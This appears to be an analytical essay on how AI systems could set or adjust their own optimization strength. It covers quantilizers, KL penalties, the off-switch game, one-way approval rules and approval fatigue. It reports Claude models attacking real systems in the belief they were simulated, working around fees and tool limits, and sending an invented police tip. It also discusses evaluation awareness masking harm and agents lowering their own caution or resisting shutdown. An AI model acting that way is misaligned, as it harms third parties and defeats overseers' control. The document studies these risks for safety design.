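These papers study websites, simulated robots, recorded ratings and control systems with few unknowns. We can only infer how well their guarantees would hold for a general-purpose agent, such as one that handles files, email and purchases for its user.

A *safe starting point* is the easiest assumption to meet approximately, because the agent can begin by imitating what people normally do. But normal behaviour is safe only in situations where someone has observed it, and showing that a serious accident is very rare can take hundreds of thousands of trials.

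A *measurable safety signal* is much harder to find. SafeOpt assumes that its readings are noisy but correct on average. If the varnish sensor consistently reads 0.5 too high, the lower bound at speed 10 should be 1.5 instead of 2, and the safe distance should be 1 instead of 2. Every later certificate builds on that mistake. Some harms also appear too late to measure. For example, an agent that reveals a password may see no sign of damage for months.

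*Smoothness* does not hold for many of a computer agent's actions. If a common command for emptying a folder has one extra space before the asterisk, it also deletes everything around that folder. To use SafeOpt here, a designer would need a measure of distance that puts the two versions of this command far apart, which requires knowing in advance which differences are dangerous.

The *noise model* is also unreliable in an open environment. Dual-gatekeeper requires a known limit on outside disturbances, and SafeOpt requires errors that average out. Neither condition holds if someone plants misleading instructions on a web page that the agent reads. Wu and colleagues have a version of their method for rewards that an adversary chooses, but its extra regret grows with the inverse square of the allowance, so halving the allowance quadruples it. That version also still requires a fixed limit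 on how much any single round can lose.

Parts of such an agent's work may satisfy all four assumptions. For instance, when it adjusts how much memory a server gets, the current amount is a safe starting point, slowdowns are easy to measure, small changes usually have small effects, and the agent can reverse a bad choice within minutes.

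## What can go wrong when a system sets its own caution

An agent that adjusts its own strength setting needs a way to tell whether the change was an improvement. When it adjusts a server's memory, it can check whether the server runs faster. For its own strength, the most convenient measure is the proxy score, which rises with more strength even when the results are getting worse. In the earlier example, a language model's answers are good if the reward model ranks them between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and bad otherwise, so raising the strength until answers rank above the 90th percentile would improve the score but make the answers bad.

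| Drafts | Average proxy percentile | Chance of a good answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 40% |
| 3 | 75th | 60% |
| 10 | 91st | 35% |
| 100 | 99th | below 0.01% |

A system that chose the number of drafts to maximize the proxy score would write as many as it could, far more than the hacking threshold of three.

Adding a penalty to the criterion doesn't restrain a system that can also set the penalty's weight. Suppose a system maximizes its score minus *β* times its KL divergence, and may also choose *β*. For any given behaviour, a smaller *β* means a smaller deduction, so the total is highest when *β* is zero. The penalty restrains the system only while something other than the system fixes *β*. Zhou and colleagues' learned temperatures avoid this circularity only because a program checks each answer against the known solution.

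Designers therefore need to base the setting on something other than the score, such as the system's confidence that its plan is safe. A system can game this criterion too. Designers can train a system to report honest probabilities by penalizing the squared gap between each report and the outcome. If the cleaning robot thinks its plan has a 70% chance of being safe, reporting 90% increases its average penalty by only 0.04. If a report of 90% also unlocks a stronger setting that raises the robot's reward by more than 0.04, training will favour the exaggeration.

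### Confidence in unfamiliar situations

A system can also honestly misjudge how likely its plans are to work. Its confidence is *calibrated* if, for example, the plans it rates as 80% likely to work succeed 80% of the time. Training a language model towards a score can damage its calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The average gap was below 1 percentage point before the model's final training and about 7 points afterwards.

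The gap between confidence and accuracy can be much larger on unfamiliar material. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very hard expert questions, asked models to state their confidence in each answer. The first models tested answered fewer than 15% of the questions correctly, and all had calibration errors above 70 percentage points. These figures exaggerate the problem because the organizers kept only questions that earlier models had failed. But an agent that optimizes strongly also tends to end up in cases where its estimates fail.

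Overconfidence leads to a bad setting. By the square-root rule for quantilizers, a robot that puts its proxy's average overestimate at 0.005 should use *q* = 0.1. If the average overestimate in a new house is actually 0.08, the right setting is 0.4, which guarantees a true value of 0.6, while 0.1 guarantees only 0.15.

The most detailed evidence about agents comes from four security incidents involving Claude, a family of AI models made by Anthropic, which published an assessment of the incidents in September 2026. In each case, a model was doing an exercise that asked it to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret text. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment, and the models attacked real systems. The models had no numerical strength setting, but their belief about whether they were in a simulation served a similar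 function, because an attack on a simulated company harms nobody.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote that it was in a simulation. To test whether the evidence supported this, Anthropic showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the evidence came from a real system.

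So the same model judged the same evidence differently when it had a task to finish. Anthropic also reran the incident from various points with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more willing to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real and decided it was connected to a replica of the entire internet. It later realized its mistake and stopped at once, but in most of the reruns it carried on.

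Evidence about permission had more effect. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident during its own testing of Mythos 5. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated it in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

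A designer could correct a constant overconfidence by subtracting a margin. An error that grows when the evidence would block the task is harder to correct, because ordinary calibration tests use questions whose answers don't affect any task. Anthropic's experiment suggests that designers could partly correct this error by asking a copy of the model that hasn't been given the task to assess the evidence. The copy should probably not read the agent's arguments. Anthropic found that one of its automated monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

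### Evidence that the system can influence

A copy without the task can still judge only the evidence that reaches it, and the agent's actions help determine that evidence. The robot in the shower, for example, could not tell whether its reward was real without information from elsewhere.

Everitt and colleagues call this kind of information *decoupled* feedback, because the agent learns about the reward of one place while it is in another. Suppose a house has only a kitchen and a shower, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them gives false readings. With ordinary feedback, the robot reads 0 for the kitchen while in the kitchen and 1 for the shower while in the shower. With decoupled feedback, it gets both readings in both places. The table lists which places would have to be faulty for each possible pair of true rewards.

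| True reward of kitchen, shower | Faulty places, ordinary feedback | Faulty places, decoupled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | None | None |
| 0, 0 | Shower | Both |
| 1, 1 | Kitchen | Both |
| 1, 0 | Both | Both |

Since at most one place is faulty, ordinary feedback lets the robot rule out only the last row, and it cannot tell whether the shower is worth anything. With decoupled feedback, it can rule out every row but the first.

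Two places were enough here because they agreed. If they had disagreed, the robot could not have known which was right, so a majority vote needs more than 2*k* places when up to *k* may be faulty. A single place that the designers have made safe is also enough. Everitt and colleagues prove that a robot that can check every reward in one of these ways eventually learns them all. The Bayesian agent, which could otherwise settle on a corrupt place forever, then does as well as possible in the long run. The bound on the expected learning time is about 49 million steps for ten places at most three steps apart and four possible actions, although a sensible search would be far quicker than the random one in the proof.

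An agent can get decoupled feedback by watching what a person chooses, by learning from stories, or by receiving an occasional careful evaluation from a supervisor. Each of these can still fail. For example, Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that finds a place where the only stories it receives are about its own greatness. They also note that assuming only a few places are faulty is more reasonable for broken sensors than for a supervisor who makes systematic mistakes.

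The robot's own accident log is weaker evidence for setting its strength than the owner's inspections or a separate varnish sensor, because the log may be wrong for the same reason that the robot is. Three cameras that run the same faulty software should count as one source. The number of faulty sources, *k*, also depends on what the robot can do. If it can edit its log, disable a sensor and mislead the owner, *k* is at least three, and a majority is reliable only with seven or more sources.

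The robot can also bias the evidence without falsifying any of it. If one afternoon in twenty goes badly, an owner who inspects 60 afternoons at random has a 95% chance of finding a bad one. If the robot instead calls her in only after afternoons it expects to pass, she may find none. A majority vote would not detect this, because every report is true.

### What weak optimization reveals about strong optimization

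Even honest evidence from independent sources covers only the settings the system has already used. How far it applies to stronger settings depends on which of the four mechanisms in *Embedded Agency* is at work.

Regressional error grows gradually. A robot that measures how far its choices fall short of what it expected when it picks the best of three options can predict fairly well what will happen with thirty. Causal error is also visible early if someone looks for it. Suppose clean houses usually smell of polish, and the robot uses a smell sensor as its proxy for cleanliness. An owner who inspects the floors will notice as soon as the robot starts spraying polish on dirty ones.

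Extremal error may give no warning. If a robot has left its camera lens alone only because it has never considered taping over it, its record doesn't show what it will do once it considers the option. Adversarial error can itself produce a good record. *Embedded Agency* observes that a search through a rich enough set of possibilities may produce a component that is itself an optimizer, with a different aim. Such a component has a reason to appear to share the system's objective, so its good behaviour while it is weak is poor evidence of what it will do later.

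How suddenly the trouble starts also depends on the method. In the earlier KL penalty example, one answer in 10,000 was worthless, but the reward model gave it a perfect score. The table shows what happens as the system halves its penalty weight.

| Penalty weight | Worthless answers | Chance of seeing none in 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.11% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 1.25% | 53% |
| 0.05 | 57% | practically zero |

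A system that starts with a weight of 0.2 and halves it whenever it has given 50 answers without a worthless one has about a 50% chance of reaching 0.05, where most of its answers are worthless. A quantilizer cannot change this abruptly, because halving *q* at most doubles the probability of any action. This is a good reason to prefer quantilizers in a system that adjusts its own strength. However, the limit applies only to how often the system takes an action, so it gives no protection if the action becomes more harmful, for instance because someone has learned to exploit it.

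### Behaviour in tests and in use

Designers could instead test the strong setting in an environment where failures harm nobody. The results are informative only if the system would behave the same way in deployment, but recent models often suspect they are being tested. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

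Anthropic examined models' internal activity for cases where awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such cases in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

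*where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, voiced suspicions that it was being tested in 10 to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3% for its predecessors. The evaluation organization Apollo Research later tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and found so much evaluation awareness that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

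Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and causes harm 5% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases but never in real use, the measured rate of harm is 0.2%, while the rate in real use is 5%. The model would have a 55% chance of completing 300 trials without causing harm, and evaluators would normally take such a result as strong evidence that the rate is below 1%. UK AISI's figure does not imply that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way. Apollo Research (2026) treats the possibility as a serious threat to tests for deception, since a model that can deceive and can recognize a test may behave more safely during it.

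In the security incidents, by contrast, the belief that nothing was real was associated with more harmful behaviour. When Anthropic later recreated the Mythos 5 incident in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the test might overstate how dangerous these newer models are in use.

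Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even if the model says it knows it is in one. This seems right, because the models they studied often reached that conclusion for invalid reasons and could make the same mistake in the real world. Good behaviour deserves less weight, because a model may behave well only because it recognises the test. UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but could not rule out that awareness of the test had affected the result. An optimization-strength setting that responds to test results should therefore fall readily after a bad result and rise only slightly after a good one.

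Monitoring a system in real use avoids the artificial setting, but it is also becoming harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### A quantilizer that builds a maximizer

A system may also cause strong optimization while keeping its own strength setting low. For example, an AI might accept any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of painting a car pink. One such plan is to build a second AI that maximizes that chance, and the rule gives the first AI no reason to choose a gentler plan.

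A quantilizer has more protection, because it can raise the probability of building a maximizer by at most a factor of 1/*q*. Suppose one ordinary action in 10,000 starts a program that searches without limit for the highest camera score. If these actions have the highest proxy scores, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has a 1% chance of taking one at each decision, and a 63% chance of taking at least one in its first hundred decisions. Once the program is running, *q* does not limit how strongly it optimizes.

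Taylor's bound still holds here, since any harm the program does counts as harm from starting it. But the harm of ordinary behaviour is hard to measure. A person who starts such a program usually watches it and stops it if something goes wrong. If the robot doesn't, the same action is more harmful when the robot takes it, and a designer who has only observed people will underestimate the risk.

The robot's strength setting creates the same problem in a simpler form. If the robot can change *q*, lowering it will score highly on the proxy, because stronger optimization leads to higher scores. If one ordinary action in 1,000 lowers *q*, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 may do so in one decision out of ten. It will then choose the next change from a narrower, higher-scoring set of actions. A designer can prevent this by making *q* impossible for the robot to change or by limiting who may lower it.

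Some quantilizing agents, however, have no reason to replace themselves. A quantilizer gets the highest proxy score possible under a limit on how much more likely it can make any action than a baseline distribution does. If it judges successors by the same standard, it will reject a maximizer for breaking the limit, and no successor within the limit can score higher than it already does. This stability depends on the limit being part of the agent's goal. An agent that applies the limit only to its actions, and ranks successors by proxy score alone, would still have reason to replace itself with a maximizer.

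Stability also requires the agent to keep to its plans. Suppose it quantilizes at *q* = 0.1 to choose a plan for the whole afternoon, then reconsiders halfway through and quantilizes again at 0.1 for the remaining hours. Some combinations of actions can then become 100 times as likely as in ordinary behaviour, instead of 10 times. The agent adds optimization each time it reconsiders, even though *q* stays the same.

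### Deference that fades

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) analyses another approach, which gives the agent a reason of its own to accept correction. A robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether it may act. The robot wants what the human wants but is unsure what that is. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is at least as good as either alternative, because the human will allow the action if it is good and prevent it if it is bad.

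Suppose using the new cleaning fluid is worth 10 if it is harmless and −20 if it is harmful, and leaving the floor alone is worth 0. The owner knows which kind of fluid it is but may make a mistake when she gives her decision. The table gives the average value of each choice.

| Robot's estimate of the chance of harm | Act now | Wait, owner never errs | Wait, owner errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
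| 20% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

If the robot thinks there is a 20% chance that the fluid is harmful, waiting for the owner is much better, even if she sometimes errs. The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident that the fluid is harmless. Below about 2.6%, the robot does better by not asking an owner who errs 5% of the time. A similar cutoff exists if she never errs but asking her has a small downside. The robot's deference is therefore a responsive form of caution, and it disappears as the robot learns, much as in Cohen and Hutter's design.

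The robot may also stop deferring for a bad reason. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Carey constructs cases in which designers make a mistake in the set of possible reward functions they give the robot, and the mistake removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Suppose the designers' list includes every possible trade-off between speed and shine but leaves out damage to varnish, and every objective on the list gives the fluid a value between 5 and 10. When the owner presses the off switch to save her floor, the robot's uncertainty about speed and shine gives it no reason to stop, because stopping isn't better under any objective on the list. The robot therefore concludes that she has made a mistake.

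The Arbital article *Problem of fully updated deference* describes a more general difficulty. An uncertain AI can do better by continuing to run and learning everything it can from observing its designers than by letting them shut it down. This holds even if the designers know more about its true objective than it does, which they might hope would be reason enough for it to accept shutdown. After the AI has learned all it can, it learns nothing new from a shutdown command and has no further reason to obey. Any remaining uncertainty is about things that the command cannot clarify.

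If the robot has correctly learned what the owner wants, this loss of deference is useful. In the last row of the table, asking the fallible owner lowers the average value by 0.3. But if the robot estimates a 1% chance of harm and the real chance is 20%, acting without asking lowers it by 3.4. The argument that deference is no longer necessary therefore depends on the robot being well calibrated, even though deference was supposed to guard against poor calibration.

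Designers could instead require the robot to give every conceivable objective some probability, so that a shutdown command always carries some information. In principle, this prevents the kind of failure Carey describes, if the designers can list every conceivable objective. In practice, when the owner sometimes errs, a very small probability is not enough to make it worthwhile for the robot to ask. A more promising argument is that people's wishes change and that people keep learning about their situation. A robot that allows for this would never finish learning, so it would keep having reasons to ask, but only about matters it expects to change.

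Carey concludes instead that obedience to a shutdown command should depend on weaker assumptions. For example, it might require only that one small, verified component works correctly, not that the designers get the robot's entire set of beliefs and possible objectives right. He also finds difficulties with simple ways of doing this.

### Restrictions treated as obstacles

People also restrain software agents with fees, passwords and limits on the tools they can use. An agent that decides how cautious to be would need to recognize an unexpected barrier as a reason to slow down. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models found a way around such barriers instead of stopping.

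The cases fall into four groups. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, adds that the server belonged to a university, the fee was for a state agency's database, and Claude used the form to send a police department an invented tip.

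A fee or a limit on a tool is evidence about what somebody wants. The models already had that evidence when they acted, so better information about the world would not have been enough to make them cautious. The cases resemble the security incidents in this respect, although Anthropic considers the cases significantly less severe and says they had minimal impact.

The cases do not show how common the behaviour is. Rijo points out that Anthropic does not disclose the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected, so the models may have stopped at a barrier far more often than they went around one. The models also had no adjustable strength setting, so the cases cannot show whether a responsive setting would have done better or worse than a constant one. Anthropic responded without relying on the models' judgment, cutting off live internet access in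 all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour.

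## Fixed limits, outside adjustment and one-way rules

When Anthropic cut off internet access, it imposed a limit that the models had no part in choosing. Designers can set optimization strength the same way, or they can let someone else control it. The table compares four possible controllers.

| Who holds the setting | Evidence | Speed of reaction | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers, with a constant or a schedule | Tests before release | Only when they issue an update | Conditions change and the setting no longer suits them |
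| An outside process that measures results | Graded samples of the system's work | Days or weeks, until it has enough samples | It misses rare or delayed harm |
| A user or operator | What they see of the work | Seconds, if they are watching | They stop checking, or they want more output |
| The system, within bounds | Everything it observes | Every decision | Its evidence is wrong for the same reason as its plans |

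A constant is easy to audit, and nothing that happens during use can corrupt it. HedgeTune produces a constant by calibrating once against graded answers. Repeating that calibration during use would make HedgeTune an outside process.

Outside processes can be slow. Suppose the cleaning robot's owner inspects its work on one afternoon in twenty, chosen at random, and a new, softer varnish makes the robot's usual setting harmful. She finds the damage after 20 afternoons on average if it is visible every afternoon, and after 200 if it is visible on only one afternoon in ten. The robot might notice the softer varnish on its first brush stroke, so a design that ignores the robot's observations gives up the fastest warning available.

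Several parties can share control of *q*. The designers might restrict it to between 0.05 and 1 and let the robot choose within that range. Taylor's bound then limits the robot's expected harm per decision to 20 times that of ordinary behaviour, however badly the robot misjudges its situation.

### Reasoning effort is a separate control

Users of public models can already adjust something that resembles optimization strength, called *reasoning effort*. It controls how much computing a model does before it answers, mostly by writing out intermediate steps. The vendor decides which levels exist and which one is the default, and whoever runs the model can usually pick another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a security evaluation in which the testing company Trajectory Labs ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at "max" effort and several Claude models at "high".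 Sometimes the system makes part of the choice. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it included a router that decides from each question whether to answer quickly or reason at length.

A system can use more compute without optimizing a proxy more strongly. Suppose it can make sixteen calls to a noisy automated judge. If it writes sixteen drafts, scores each once and returns the best, its KL divergence from ordinary behaviour can reach 1.84 nats. If it instead uses the sixteen calls to score two drafts eight times each, it searches less hard for a high score, and the divergence cannot exceed 0.19 nats. Averaging the eight scores for each draft also makes independent noise 2.8 times smaller.

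Low effort does not make a system cautious. If training has pushed a model towards flattering answers, its low-effort answers will flatter too. Higher effort can help or harm, depending on how the model uses it. A coding agent that has to make a program pass its tests can use the extra computation to find the bug or a way to alter the tests. Trajectory Labs ran each model at only one effort level, so its results cannot show how effort affects safety.

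### When adjustment beats a low constant

Suppose a designer can keep the strength low permanently, or raise it whenever some signal permits, such as a good inspection result. Let the value of the permanently low setting be zero, and let

- *p* be the probability that the higher strength is safe,
- *a* be the rate of correct permission, meaning how often the signal permits the higher strength when it is safe,
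- *f* be the rate of false permission, meaning how often the signal permits it when it is unsafe,
- *G* be the gain from using the higher strength safely, and *L* the loss from using it when it is unsafe.

If the signal refuses, the system stays at the low setting and nothing changes. Adjustment is therefore better on average when

*p* × *a* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *L*.

If raising the strength has a 90% chance of being safe, the signal permits 80% of safe increases, a safe increase gains 1 and an unsafe one loses 1,000, then the left side is 0.72 and the right side is 100 × *f*. The false-permission rate *f* must therefore stay below 0.72% for the average result to be a gain. Using a signal with a false-permission rate of 0.5% gains 0.22 per decision on average, while using one with a rate of 1% loses 0.28. Always raising the strength without consulting a signal would lose an average of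 99.1 per decision.

The limit depends heavily on the size of the loss. If the loss were 10, adjustment would still be worthwhile with a signal that gave false permission 72% of the time. If the loss were a million, the limit would be about 7 in a million. The limit also depends on *p*, the chance of safety, which somebody has to estimate. If the true chance is 50% instead of 90%, the limit falls from 0.72% to 0.08%.

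Showing with 95% confidence that a signal meets the 0.72% limit takes about 415 unsafe cases with no false permissions. If one case in ten is unsafe, the test needs about 4,150 cases in total, and someone has to know which ones are unsafe.

These figures also assume the system cannot influence the signal, for example by choosing which afternoons the owner inspects. Suppose the signal's own rate of false permission is 0.5%, but the system can make sure it gets permission in some share of unsafe cases.

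| Share of unsafe cases in which the system secures permission | Rate of false permission | Average gain per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50% | 0.22 |
| 0.1% | 0.60% | 0.12 |
| 1% | 1.50% | −0.78 |
| 10% | 10.45% | −9.73 |

Adjustment stops being worthwhile once the system can do this in about one in 450 unsafe cases. Even if the signal made no mistakes of its own, the limit would be one in 139.

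A system can raise the rate without falsifying anything if it is allowed to ask again after a refusal. When the two checks err independently, asking again raises correct permission from 80% to 96% but doubles false permission to almost 1%, which turns an average gain of 0.22 into a loss of 0.13. Requiring both checks to grant permission lowers correct permission to 64% and false permission to 0.0025%, and raises the average gain to 0.57. This second rule helps only if the checks don't make the same mistakes.

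### Lowering alone, raising with approval

In this example, wrongly lowering the strength forfeits a gain of 1, while wrongly raising it causes a loss of 1,000. A *one-way rule* therefore lets the system lower its own strength at any time but requires outside approval to raise it again. The system should lower its strength whenever it estimates more than about a 0.1% chance that the current setting is unsafe, so even weak evidence is enough, including its own uncertain impressions.

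The rule also removes the reward for exaggerating confidence, as long as the approver does not rely on the system's own reports. A robot that reports being 90% sure of its plan instead of 70% gains nothing, because its report cannot raise its strength setting. If the robot ignores a warning and does not slow down, it stays at a strength that somebody approved. That strength may no longer be safe, so an outside process must also be able to lower the setting.

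Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a partial version of this. In its *auto mode*, an automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This limits the agent's actions rather than how strongly it optimizes, but it likewise tightens without anyone having to notice a problem.

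A one-way rule is ineffective if the system can start a stronger program to do the work, or responds to a refusal by finding another route. In one case inside Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026 for its own models, covers both problems. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, reports that models would have to stay within the bounds their operators request and could not expand their own goals. Any sub-agents would have to work under limits at least as strict and obey shutdown instructions. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The Claude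 models that got past a fee and a limit on a tool would have broken this rule.

Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it published the document, but plans to use a revised version to guide model development from 2027. The draft is therefore evidence of what one developer wants, and nobody yet knows how reliably a model trained on it would accept failure. A model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation might not recognize that it is working around anything.

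One-way rules have drawbacks even when systems obey them. A system that gets permission in 80% of safe cases misses one safe opportunity in five. Lowering the strength can also cause harm, for example if a robot stops mopping halfway and leaves bleach on the floor. Outsiders can exploit the rule by planting false warnings that make the system slow down.

Optimization strength also tends to drift downwards. Suppose the robot has a 5% chance of a false alarm each week and doubles *q* after each one. It will average about 2.6 false alarms a year, enough to raise *q* from 0.1 to about 0.6, where the robot does little more than imitate people. One remedy is to let each reduction in strength expire after a fixed time, so that the robot returns to the last approved strength but never exceeds it. This weakens the rule slightly, because a real danger may outlast the reduction.

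The other remedy is to ask for approval after each false alarm. This means two or three requests a year for one robot, and about 700 a day for a company with 100,000 robots.

### Approvers who stop checking

When people face many requests, they can stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this *approval fatigue* among users of Claude Code, which by default used to ask before running each command. Users approved 97% of the requests, though that figure alone is weak evidence of inattention because most of the commands were probably safe.

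Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions got longer. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than developers who were.

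Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and both kinds of approver permit 97% of safe commands. By the break-even formula, human approval is then better than running no commands as long as the harm from a dangerous command is less than about 1,100 times the benefit from a safe one. For auto mode, the limit is about 8,800 times.

Combining the two would have helped very little. Auto mode alone would have stopped 937 of the 1,053, and the testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, which would have raised the total to 943. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed. A second approval adds little when both approvers tend to miss the same commands, as they did here.

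Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode and may have used different modes for different work.

An automated approver can miss attacks. Apollo Research built synthetic attacks to get past auto mode, and Anthropic used some of them to strengthen it. The share of attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating this as the miss rate in ordinary use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find failures. But a system that influences its own approval would also look for failures, and 7% is about ten times the limit in the example with a loss of 1,000. For high-stakes changes to working systems, Anthropic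 still recommends that people review the actions themselves.

People may review more carefully when requests are fewer and larger. Claude Code users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The gap suggests that users were reading the plans, but it doesn't measure how well they spot danger, because they may have rejected many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking an approach. A monthly request to raise a strength setting, with the inspection results attached, would be more like a plan than an individual permission request.

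### Pressure to raise the setting

People also loosen limits on purpose. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of millions of interactions, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without manual approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with 750 or more sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced some advance approval with monitoring and interrupting, which is faster but means they can stop a harmful action only after it has begun.

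Turns at the 99.9th percentile of length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth did not jump when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that users were giving existing models more freedom. The study attributes the trend to growing trust, but adds that some of it may reflect users configuring the product to their taste. Both explanations could hold even if nobody had measured whether the extra freedom was safe.

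By June 2026, nearly half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written rules that allowed almost any command. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. In August, Anthropic made auto mode, which ignores these rules while it is running, the default for new sessions on several plans. Users can still choose another mode, and administrators can fix the default for a whole organization.

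This moved part of the control from users to the vendor, which also faces commercial pressure. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more code changes. If a product does more work when interrupted less, its vendor has a reason to reduce interruptions, even if, as here, the vendor's evidence also favours the change on safety grounds.

Operators can be tempted to raise a strength setting slightly each time. Suppose an operator repeatedly reduces *q* by 10%. Each cut is expected to improve the proxy score and raises the bound on expected harm by only 11%. After 22 cuts, *q* has fallen from 0.1 to about 0.01, and the bound is about ten times higher.

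The operator would not see the danger of any single cut in the accident records. If a cut raised the accident rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1.11 in 1,000, she would need about 1.3 million trials at each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, but she would see the higher proxy score almost immediately. Each cut therefore looks reasonable on the evidence she has, and she may not learn that she has passed the hacking threshold until the harm is large.

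An approver can counter this by comparing each request with the last thoroughly checked setting, not the current one. By that measure, the 22nd cut is a request for ten times the risk. Deriving *q* from a measured error also leaves less room for bargaining than choosing it by hand, though an operator who wants a stronger setting can still argue for a lower error estimate.

### A target range instead of a strength

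Much of this pressure exists because a stronger setting is always expected to produce a higher score. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) design an agent that accepts any average result within a target range, so a higher score is not automatically better. People set this range, which the paper calls an *aspiration*.

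A target can cover several quantities at once. One of the paper's examples is to buy a total of ten apples or oranges for at most €1 each. A target can also consist of probabilities, such as at least a 95% chance that the car ends up pink and at most a 1% chance that paint gets on anything else.

Suppose the cleaning robot should remove 60 to 70 grams of dirt on average. For each action, it calculates which averages it could still reach afterwards. It could reach 20 to 50 grams after a quick sweep and 80 to 120 after a deep clean. Neither range includes the target, so the robot shifts the target just far enough to fit inside each range. This gives 40 to 50 grams for the quick sweep and 80 to 90 for the deep clean. Choosing between the two actions with equal probability brings the average back to 60 to 70. The robot then carries the shifted target for its chosen action into the next step and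 repeats the procedure.

Dima and colleagues prove that if any policy can meet the original target, their method will meet it too. The guarantee applies to the average across afternoons. In this example, the robot never aims for 60 to 70 grams on any particular afternoon once it has chosen its first action. If variation between afternoons matters, the agent can favour actions that reduce it.

Many policies usually meet the same target, so the agent can choose among them based on safety. It can stay close to a default policy learned from people, or avoid situations from which it could make its surroundings very unpredictable. Dima and colleagues advise against fully optimizing these safety criteria either. They suggest choosing actions at random, with safer actions more likely, partly for the same reason that a quantilizer chooses at random.

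If the target is "at least 60 grams", the agent starts as a *satisficer*, which accepts any result that meets a threshold. But the method can narrow the target at later steps, giving it an upper limit below the maximum. The agent therefore avoids maximizing in more situations than an ordinary satisficer does.

A system can meet its target even when the measure is wrong. If the robot measures dirt with a camera, it can meet a 65-gram target by sweeping 65 grams of crumbs under the rug. It has no reason to go to extremes for a 66th gram, but only the additional safety criteria can steer it away from hiding the crumbs.

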